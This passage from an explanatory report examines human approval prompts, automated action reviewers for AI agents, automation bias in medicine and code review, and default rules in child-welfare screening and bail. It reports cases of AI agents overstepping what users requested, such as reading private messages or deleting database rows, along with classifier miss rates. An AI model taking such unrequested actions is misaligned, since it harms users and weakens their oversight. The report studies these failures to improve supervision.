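| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

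Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of organising it around the consequence is less certain, because the data are consistent with anything from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. With the best prompt, people took about twice as long to answer as with the short description and still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory.

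Fewer prompts might also help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant. The assistant attempted 18 actions, and seven of them, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had requested.

People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven that went too far. A second group, prompted only for 10 actions that an AI model had picked out, including all seven, blocked 53.9% of the seven. Screening raised the share of prompts that deserved a refusal from 39% to 70%, but people didn't become more likely to refuse. Neither group saw enough prompts to become very tired of them, so the study can't show what would happen after hundreds.

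A third group wrote its own rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money. It blocked about 40% of excessive actions, the lowest share of any group. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then often approved the requests they received. Of the 148 excessive actions that ran, users had personally approved 133. Yan recruited some of this group separately, so the comparison with the other groups is not fully randomised.

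Some of these approvals were made with care. Among people who approved every action individually, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Both actions went beyond the request, but a user might reasonably welcome the call.

The studies used different people and tasks, so their results are only loosely comparable.

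| Study and prompt | Requests that people should have refused | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, routine prompts | One per session, sometimes after 50 or more prompts | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, organised around the consequence | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |
| Yan, every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Yan, after screening by an AI model | 7 of 10 | 53.9% |

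People stopped far more bad requests in the studies where such requests were common. This fits the evidence that false alarms weaken people's responses, because a request to approve a harmless action is much like a false alarm. Agents rarely propose anything dangerous in ordinary use, so Anthropic's experiment is probably the most realistic of the three in how often bad requests appear.

Software could also reduce the number of prompts by predicting how each user would answer. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a study in which people responded to imagined requests from a future personal assistant. A model trained on their answers predicted users' decisions with 85.1% accuracy. But an action isn't safe just because the model correctly predicts that the user would approve it, and a model trained on clicks from tired users could learn to approve everything.

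### Confirmations in browser agents

OpenAI's browser agents asked for approval more selectively. ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, could browse websites and act on them for the user. OpenAI trained it to ask for confirmation before actions with outside effects, such as completing a purchase or sending an email.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the test cases where it should have. OpenAI considers this an underestimate because of faults in the test. Among critical actions, the rate was 100% for financial transactions and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. These figures measure how often the agent asked, not whether the user noticed a wrong amount or recipient before approving.

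On sensitive sites such as email and banking, the agent also used "Watch Mode", which paused the work if the user became inactive or left the conversation. This requires the user to be present but can't ensure that they are paying attention. For logins, the agent handed control of the browser to the user, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. That is a stronger form of mandatory action because the user has to do the step, not just approve it.

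OpenAI included a similar pause in Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent that it launched in October 2025. Software developer Simon Willison objected that the main defence seemed to be expecting users to watch the agent carefully at all times. OpenAI's security chief described further protections the next day, but the objection to relying on supervision still applies, because watching an agent do routine work for half an hour is tedious and an agent that needs constant watching saves the user little time.

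OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent, and Hawkins (2026), in *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser*, reports that it has also discontinued Atlas. The published test results therefore describe older systems, and they don't establish whether people examine rare confirmations more carefully than routine prompts.

### Why people reject plans more often than commands

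Claude Code users reject 3% of approval prompts but 39% of the plans Claude proposes. Anthropic cites this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. That is plausible, because a plan describes the whole task in ordinary language and appears before Claude has changed anything. A developer may also find it easier to judge whether a plan matches her intentions than whether a long command is safe.

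But the rejection rates don't show how carefully users examine what they approve. Perfectly careful users would also reject 3% of commands and 39% of plans if those were the shares that deserved rejection. Hospital override rates have the same weakness.

Developers might reject a plan even if it is safe. The third option in Claude Code's plan dialogue is to keep planning and tell Claude what to change. A developer might choose this because she prefers another design or forgot to mention a requirement. People who ask for a plan may also be more interested in the details than those who let the agent start at once.

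A fair test would plant equally serious dangers in plans and commands, then count how many dangers people caught in each. Even if people caught more in plans, approving a plan wouldn't replace checking individual actions. A plan to "clean up old files" may be sensible, but the command that carries it out could delete the wrong folder.

### Automated review in place of most prompts

Anthropic and OpenAI now use AI to handle most of the approval requests that users once had to answer. Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026. In current versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions on every plan normally start in auto mode. OpenAI introduced Auto-review in April 2026 as an option between frequent prompts and unrestricted access.

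Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user in manual mode, but the reviewing agent approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer method after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

The number of interruptions thus fell from 720 to three, which leaves time for more informative prompts. People took 33 seconds with the best prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues. At that rate, answering 720 prompts would take more than six and a half hours, and answering three would take less than two minutes. OpenAI doesn't report whether its staff examined the three more carefully.

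The reviewing agent caught 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent went too far, for example by making an irreversible change. It also approved about 99% of requests that users had approved. OpenAI treats the second figure as a measure of convenience, which is sensible, because agreeing with users is weak evidence of safety if the users weren't reading the requests.

In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic describes testing its classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude attempted a dangerous action while trying to be helpful. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%.

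That version examined actions in two steps. A fast first check missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower second check of everything the first had flagged cut false blocks to 0.4% of harmless actions but raised misses to 17% of dangerous ones. Anthropic thus accepted more missed dangerous actions in exchange for far fewer interruptions, which suits routine work better than payment systems.

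In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. For instance, a user might ask Claude to clean up a pull request without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history. The user knows what she meant, so her review could help in such cases. Results from the 1,053 testers may understate this benefit, because the testers were working on someone else's tasks.

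Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Serious meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. The difference supports the experiment's result, but users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. Because the percentages cover only flagged sessions, the auto mode rate would also look too low if auto mode sessions were more likely to be flagged for harmless reasons.

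Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. It says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already examines every action carefully. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes one customer, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, who checks each action by hand when working on live systems. Another customer, a manager at the healthcare technology company Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the product, so these examples don't show how common such habits are.

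Anthropic gives this advice even though its experiment showed that people reviewed actions badly. The advice and the result are compatible if people pay more attention when they have chosen to supervise a risky task, but none of these studies tests that directly. The refund company could test it with its own ask rule by occasionally showing a clearly wrong deployment command in the prompt, as Anthropic did, and recording how many developers refuse. Approving the command would do nothing dangerous.

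## Does mandatory action reduce errors or move them elsewhere?

Mandatory action can reduce errors on a sensitive path and still cause others elsewhere. People may look less carefully at work the tool didn't flag, follow findings that are wrong, or finish good work too late. Colleagues who review dismissed findings may get too many to examine properly, and some staff will find a route the rule doesn't cover. There is good evidence for the first three effects, but much less for overloaded reviewers.

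### Faults the tool didn't flag

A developer who has just answered three findings about a change to the refund code may feel that she has reviewed it and stop looking for other problems. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested for a similar effect in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. They planted 48 faults in 12 small programs and compared 72 reviews by 29 developers. In a third of the reviews, the developer worked alone. In another third, the developer started from a review by GPT-4 and could keep, edit or delete its comments. In the rest, the developer started from a complete list of the planted faults, which the researchers had written but presented as the work of an AI.

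GPT-4's reviews mentioned 42% of the planted faults on average. One serious fault they missed was a converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers. Developers who started from GPT-4's reviews reported a median of 50% of the planted faults, the same as developers working alone. They kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 had raised but found few other planted faults. They also concentrated on the places GPT-4 had pointed to, commenting on 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 in the unaided reviews.

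Reviewers had almost the same odds of finding a planted fault with and without GPT-4's review, but the experiment was small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about half the odds to about double. GPT-4 is also far weaker than the models of late 2026, and a tool that finds most faults leaves fewer for people to miss. Still, these reviewers searched less broadly even though nobody required them to respond to the findings. Requiring reviewers to answer every finding could plausibly draw even more of their attention to the flagged lines.

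Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's comments only after the reviewer has submitted their own. PRAIM's safety net similarly appeared after the radiologist had made an assessment. Developers may not like the delay, though. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at WirelessCar Sweden tried a tool that reviewed code upfront and another that answered questions on request. They generally preferred the upfront review, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The approach people prefer may not be the one that helps them find faults, so a company could show findings early on ordinary work but withhold them on refund code until the human reviewer has finished.

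Radiologists faced the same problem with older software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases with and without such software. The cases included 31 interval cancers, and the software marked 16 of them. The radiologists identified cancer in 42.1% of their readings of those 31 cases when they used the software, compared with 32.2% when they didn't.

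That is a clear gain, but the radiologists may still have found fewer of the cancers that the software didn't mark. If they identified 80% of the marked cancers, they must have found only about 2% of the unmarked ones. If they identified half of the marked cancers, they found about a third of the unmarked ones, roughly their overall rate without the software. A study therefore has to report marked and unmarked cancers separately to show whether attention fell. The marks also raised the share of cases without cancer that the radiologists wanted to call back, from 16.9% to 23.9%.

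### Wrong findings that people follow

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of automation bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

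The suggestions were wrong far more often than a good screening tool's would be. The experiment also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how many of the same mammograms the radiologists would have misread without help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong AI advice in another experiment reduced the diagnostic accuracy of 223 health professionals to significantly below their unaided level, so it caused new errors. Correct advice helped them a great deal.

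The same review reports that people defer more when advice is harder to check, and that adding an explanation doesn't reliably help. This suggests attaching evidence to mandatory findings. If the AI reviewer supplies a test that reproduces the double refund, the developer can run it to check the finding. The finding is harder to check if the tool only gives a fluent paragraph about network failures.

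Doctors who use language models don't always defer to them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who had it must therefore have left much of its good advice unused.

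*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real consultations, in which a classifier did little better than chance at telling from doctors' notes which consultations had involved the chatbot. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but neither trial measured what happened when the advice was wrong. Clinicians at Penda often adopted potentially harmful recommendations in 2024, although many did so just by leaving their own plan unchanged.

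*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used written cases or structured tasks, not live conversations. A doctor with a patient in the room has less time to check the advice but can examine the patient, so the bias could be stronger or weaker in practice.

None of these experiments varied whether people had to respond. If the company's merge gate requires a reason only for dismissals, the company could make the two choices equally demanding by requiring a short reason for either one.

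### Delay and overloaded reviewers

Hard stops can delay necessary work, as they did in the Pennsylvania trial, where four patients got drugs late or not at all. Such harm is easy to overlook because a wrong refusal leaves less evidence than a wrong approval. McKay (2025) makes this point about bail in *Who decides?* If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is visible, but nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Similarly, a double refund leads to a complaint, but a false alarm that delays an urgent repair for three days may not appear in any error count.

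Requiring a colleague to approve each dismissal adds another source of delay, which can grow much faster than the number of requests. Suppose one senior engineer can review 10 dismissals a day, and requests arrive at random. In the simplest queueing model, the average time to get an answer is:

1 / (daily capacity − daily requests)

With five requests a day, developers wait a fifth of a working day on average. With nine, they wait a full day, and with 9.5, two days. The engineer can shorten the queue by examining each request less carefully, but that lets errors through again.

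There is little direct evidence on this question. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) found that judges in pretrial hearings cited risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. The pressures on these judges included high caseloads, limited resources, legal duties and public scrutiny. The study suggests that busy officials may use a score to defend a decision they would have made anyway, but it doesn't isolate the effect of workload or count errors.

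A tool can also save reviewers time. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), which handles child welfare in and around Pittsburgh, cites an estimate from Colorado that a screening algorithm reduced processing time by about 5% per referral. Whether a requirement to respond overloads reviewers therefore depends on how much work the tool saves as well as how many responses they must give.

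### Less controlled routes

Staff can get around a strict rule by doing the work where it doesn't apply. Hospital users avoided a template that contained a hard stop, and many users of coding agents have written permission rules so broad that they rarely see a prompt. The safest response is often to make it easier to disagree officially, because a logged dismissal is better than a hidden workaround. But if disagreeing takes no effort, the requirement may achieve little.

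Staff can also get around a rule by changing the tool's inputs. According to Allegheny County's Department of Human Services, call screeners sometimes reran the county's risk tool with slightly different data to understand how it calculated the score, which they had not learned in training. Someone could do the same to keep a case below a threshold, so it makes sense to log repeated runs and changes to the inputs.

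The company with the refund code could watch for similar signs after it introduces a requirement. If edits to the refund folder fall while refund logic starts appearing elsewhere, or if emergency releases become more common, some of the apparent improvement may come from people avoiding the requirement.

### Allegheny County's default investigations

Allegheny County has used a rule much like act-or-dismiss since August 2016. When someone reports that a child may be neglected, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses county records to give each referral a score from 1 to 20. If the score is 18 or higher and the household includes a child under 16, the county investigates by default, and staff need a supervisor's approval to cancel the investigation. Under the current low-risk rule, the county doesn't investigate by default if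 the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, but staff can choose to investigate without a supervisor's approval.

In an early study cited by the department, supervisors overrode about a quarter of the mandatory investigations. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that senior call screeners consistently sent a higher share of referrals for investigation.

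*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared decisions before and after the county introduced the tool. It counted a referral as a missed case if the county didn't investigate but a child was removed from home within six months. It measured unnecessary investigations in two ways, one based on removals and the other on whether investigators substantiated any allegation. The table gives each error as a share of all of each group's neglect referrals.

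| Type of error | White children, before and after | Black children, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | 1.50%, 1.17% | 3.02%, 2.70% |
| Investigated, no removal within six months | 37.0%, 35.6% | 42.8%, 41.2% |
| Investigated, no allegation substantiated | 21.7%, 17.8% | 24.8%, 20.2% |

As expected when investigation is the default, missed cases fell among the highest-scoring referrals, but investigations that led to no removal became more common. Among lower-scoring referrals, missed cases stayed about the same and unnecessary investigations fell. The default therefore didn't visibly move errors to the referrals it didn't cover, unlike the AI comments that drew code reviewers away from other lines.

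Part of the fall in missed cases is automatic, because a referral can't count as missed once someone investigates it. But the share of referrals investigated hardly changed for White children and fell by about 4 percentage points for Black children, so the county wasn't just investigating more families. The study also had no comparison group for missed cases, which is a bigger weakness. Two of its three authors built the tool and have interests in a data consultancy.

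Other evidence is less favourable. The county's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) found that, after the tool was introduced, children whose referrals were not investigated were no less likely to be referred again than before. For those aged four to six, the rate of repeat referrals rose slightly. The county had also changed its screening rules for that age group, so the tool may not have caused the rise.

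The *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* predicts whether a court will order a child's removal within two years, although the county's page on the tool says the score estimates the likelihood of harm to the child. Removal depends partly on officials' own decisions. If officials remove some children unnecessarily and overlook others, both the score and the count of missed cases will repeat those mistakes.

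The tool narrowed the racial gap in investigations by 3.3 percentage points. Before the tool, referrals involving Black children were 10.9 points more likely to lead to an investigation. For referrals with the highest scores, where the default usually applied, Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that a gap of 9.2 points fell by 6.0 points, after adjusting for differences between the referrals. The gap in removals from home also narrowed, although the evidence for that is weaker.

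The Associated Press reported that Carnegie Mellon University researchers found the tool flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for mandatory investigation in its first years. This seems to conflict with the earlier result, but both can be true, because the tool's flags can be unequal while the final decisions are less unequal than the ones staff made without the tool.

Call screeners were also fairly resistant to wrong scores. In the first year, a software fault showed them some incorrect scores, but their decisions matched the correct scores, which they hadn't seen, more closely than the incorrect ones they were shown. Unlike the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment, they had a separate account of the case from the caller, as well as county records. Independent information may protect against automation bias better than a warning to be careful. Some screeners still told researchers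 they felt pressure to follow the score, or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it.

The county introduced the score and the default together, so the study can't fully separate their effects. The large changes among the highest scores suggest the default mattered. But Rittenhouse and colleagues describe a randomised trial in Larimer County, Colorado, that gave staff access to a risk score purely as information. Access to the score reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries, so advice alone can prevent harm.

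### Kentucky's easy override

In Kentucky, judges needed much less effort to disagree with a recommendation. From June 2011, a state law recommended releasing defendants with low or moderate risk scores without money bail. Judges who disagreed had to give a reason, but *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reports that a few words on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough.

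Judges had already been using the risk levels in about 80% of cases, which let Albright estimate the effect of the recommendation separately from that of the score. For defendants near the cut-off between moderate and high risk, the recommendation alone made judges 30% to 40% more likely to set no money bail. Albright thinks the recommendation changed who would take the blame for a mistake. If a defendant committed a crime after release, only a judge who had followed the recommendation could blame the legislature.

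A log of dismissals could affect developers in the same way. A developer can blame the tool if she follows a wrong finding, but her name is on record if she dismisses a correct one, so she may accept findings she thinks are probably wrong. Reviewing accepted findings as well as dismissals would make the incentives more even.

Judges still overrode the recommendation often. Before the law, they set no money bail for about 32% of the defendants the law would later cover. Albright estimates that the whole policy raised lenient decisions by about 50%, which would bring the share to 48%. Judges would then have overridden the recommendation in about half the cases, roughly twice the rate at which Allegheny's supervisors overrode mandatory investigations.

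The effect on who stayed in jail was smaller. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the reform had little to no impact on incarceration rates, although the risk tool recommended less incarceration for a large share of defendants. One reason may be that some defendants released without money bail could have paid it and got out anyway. The change in judges' decisions also faded. The Intercept (2020) reports that more than half of it had disappeared by early 2016, and that judges faced no penalty for ignoring the scores.

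A 2019 study described by The Intercept found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black than when the defendant was white. In Allegheny, racial gaps shrank most where overrides required a supervisor's approval. The contrast suggests that easy overrides can allow old disparities to return, but the two systems differ in too many other ways to prove it.

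These Kentucky results don't show whether the overrides were accurate. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied that question in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, using bail decisions from another part of the United States. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. A hard stop would prevent the few good overrides along with the many bad ones. If a company has enough dismissals to judge each developer's record, it could let those who are usually right dismiss findings alone and ask the rest to get a colleague's agreement.

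### When more faults are caught

A simple condition shows how much attention people can afford to lose. Let h be the share of all faults that people find without the tool, and r the tool's recall. With the tool, people act on a share a of its correct findings and detect a share v of the faults it doesn't flag. They catch more faults with the tool if:

r·a + (1 − r)·v > h

Suppose people find 40% of faults on their own, the tool finds 30%, and people act on 90% of its correct findings. Solving for v gives:

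v > (0.4 − 0.3 × 0.9) / 0.7 ≈ 0.19

People's detection rate for unflagged faults could therefore fall to less than half their earlier rate for all faults, and they would still catch more faults in total.

The tool may mostly flag easy faults, which would make that margin narrower. If people would have found 80% of the flagged faults anyway, their overall rate of 40% means they were finding only about 23% of the others. A relative drop of less than a fifth in that 23% rate would then be enough for the tool to do net harm. For the same recall, a tool is more useful if it finds faults that people would miss.

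The experiment by Tufano and colleagues almost exactly broke even. With r at 0.42, a at 0.89 and h at 0.5, v has to exceed about 0.22. Since developers with GPT-4's review also found a median of 50%, v must have been close to that limit. This calculation is rough because it mixes means with medians and assumes that developers kept correct comments as often as they kept comments in general.

The condition compares using the tool with not using it. To compare mandatory action with trial mode, the extra flagged faults that people fix have to outweigh any further loss among the unflagged ones. The largest fall in v that mandatory action can cause before it does more harm than good is:

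r × (increase in a) / (1 − r)

| Recall | Action rate in trial mode | Action rate when mandatory | Largest affordable fall in v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 90% | 26 percentage points |
| 30% | 85% | 90% | 2 percentage points |
| 75% | 30% | 90% | Any fall |
| 75% | 85% | 90% | 15 percentage points |

Mandatory action catches more faults when the tool has high recall and the requirement greatly increases the action rate, even if people stop looking for the faults the tool misses. A slight loss of attention is enough to cancel the benefit when recall is low and developers already follow good advice.

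Neither formula includes false alarms. A tool with 30% recall and 30% precision, used on code with 100 faults, produces 30 correct findings and 70 false alarms. If people act on 10% of the false alarms by changing sound code, and one in five of those changes adds a fault, they add 1.4 faults. The minimum v in the first example then rises from 0.19 to 0.21. If they act on 60% of the false alarms, they add 8.4 faults and the minimum rises to 0.31. The calculation also treats all faults as equally serious and ignores delay, so a company that catches more faults may still be worse off.

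### A trial that isolates the requirement

To find out what the requirement adds, the company could randomly assign developers to three groups. The tool would run in shadow mode for the first group and in trial mode for the second. The third group would see the same findings as the second, in the same words and the same place, but couldn't merge until they had acted on each finding or dismissed it. Comparing the second and third groups would isolate the requirement's effect, and comparing them with the shadow group would show whether the tool helps at all.

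Randomising individual code changes would be easier, but a developer who has to respond to findings on one change may carry the habit, or the fatigue, into the next change, where responding is optional. Randomising whole teams prevents this and also stops colleagues from influencing one another across groups. It requires more teams than a single product usually has, so a smaller company may have to randomise developers and accept some spillover between colleagues.

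Independent reviewers who don't know which group each change came from would examine a random sample of all merged changes, including those with no findings. They would count missed faults, new faults and needless edits. The company would also record time to merge, hours spent reviewing, emergency overrides, and faults in code outside the refund folder. It would keep each developer in her assigned group for the analysis even if she moved her work elsewhere, because otherwise the trial would leave out the errors that had shifted.

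Real faults in refund code are too rare for the company to measure attention quickly, so it could plant some, with the developers' general consent and a reliable way to remove them before release. Hiding the tool's findings on half of the planted faults would measure v directly. The company could also insert a few plausible but wrong findings to see how often people accept them. Detecting a fall in v from 40% to 30% would take about 350 faults with hidden findings in each group, or more if the same developers saw several. That is far fewer than the thousands of changes needed to detect a small difference in bugs that reach customers.

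The trial would need to last long enough for habits to form. The near-hard stop on warfarin became less effective after three months, and Kentucky's judges gradually returned to their earlier habits over several years, so a six-week trial could overstate the benefit. The trial would also need a stopping rule, such as a limit on how many urgent repairs the requirement may delay by more than a day. If the mandatory group fixed more flagged faults but missed more of the suppressed ones, the company could use both rates in the break-even condition to check whether the total had improved.
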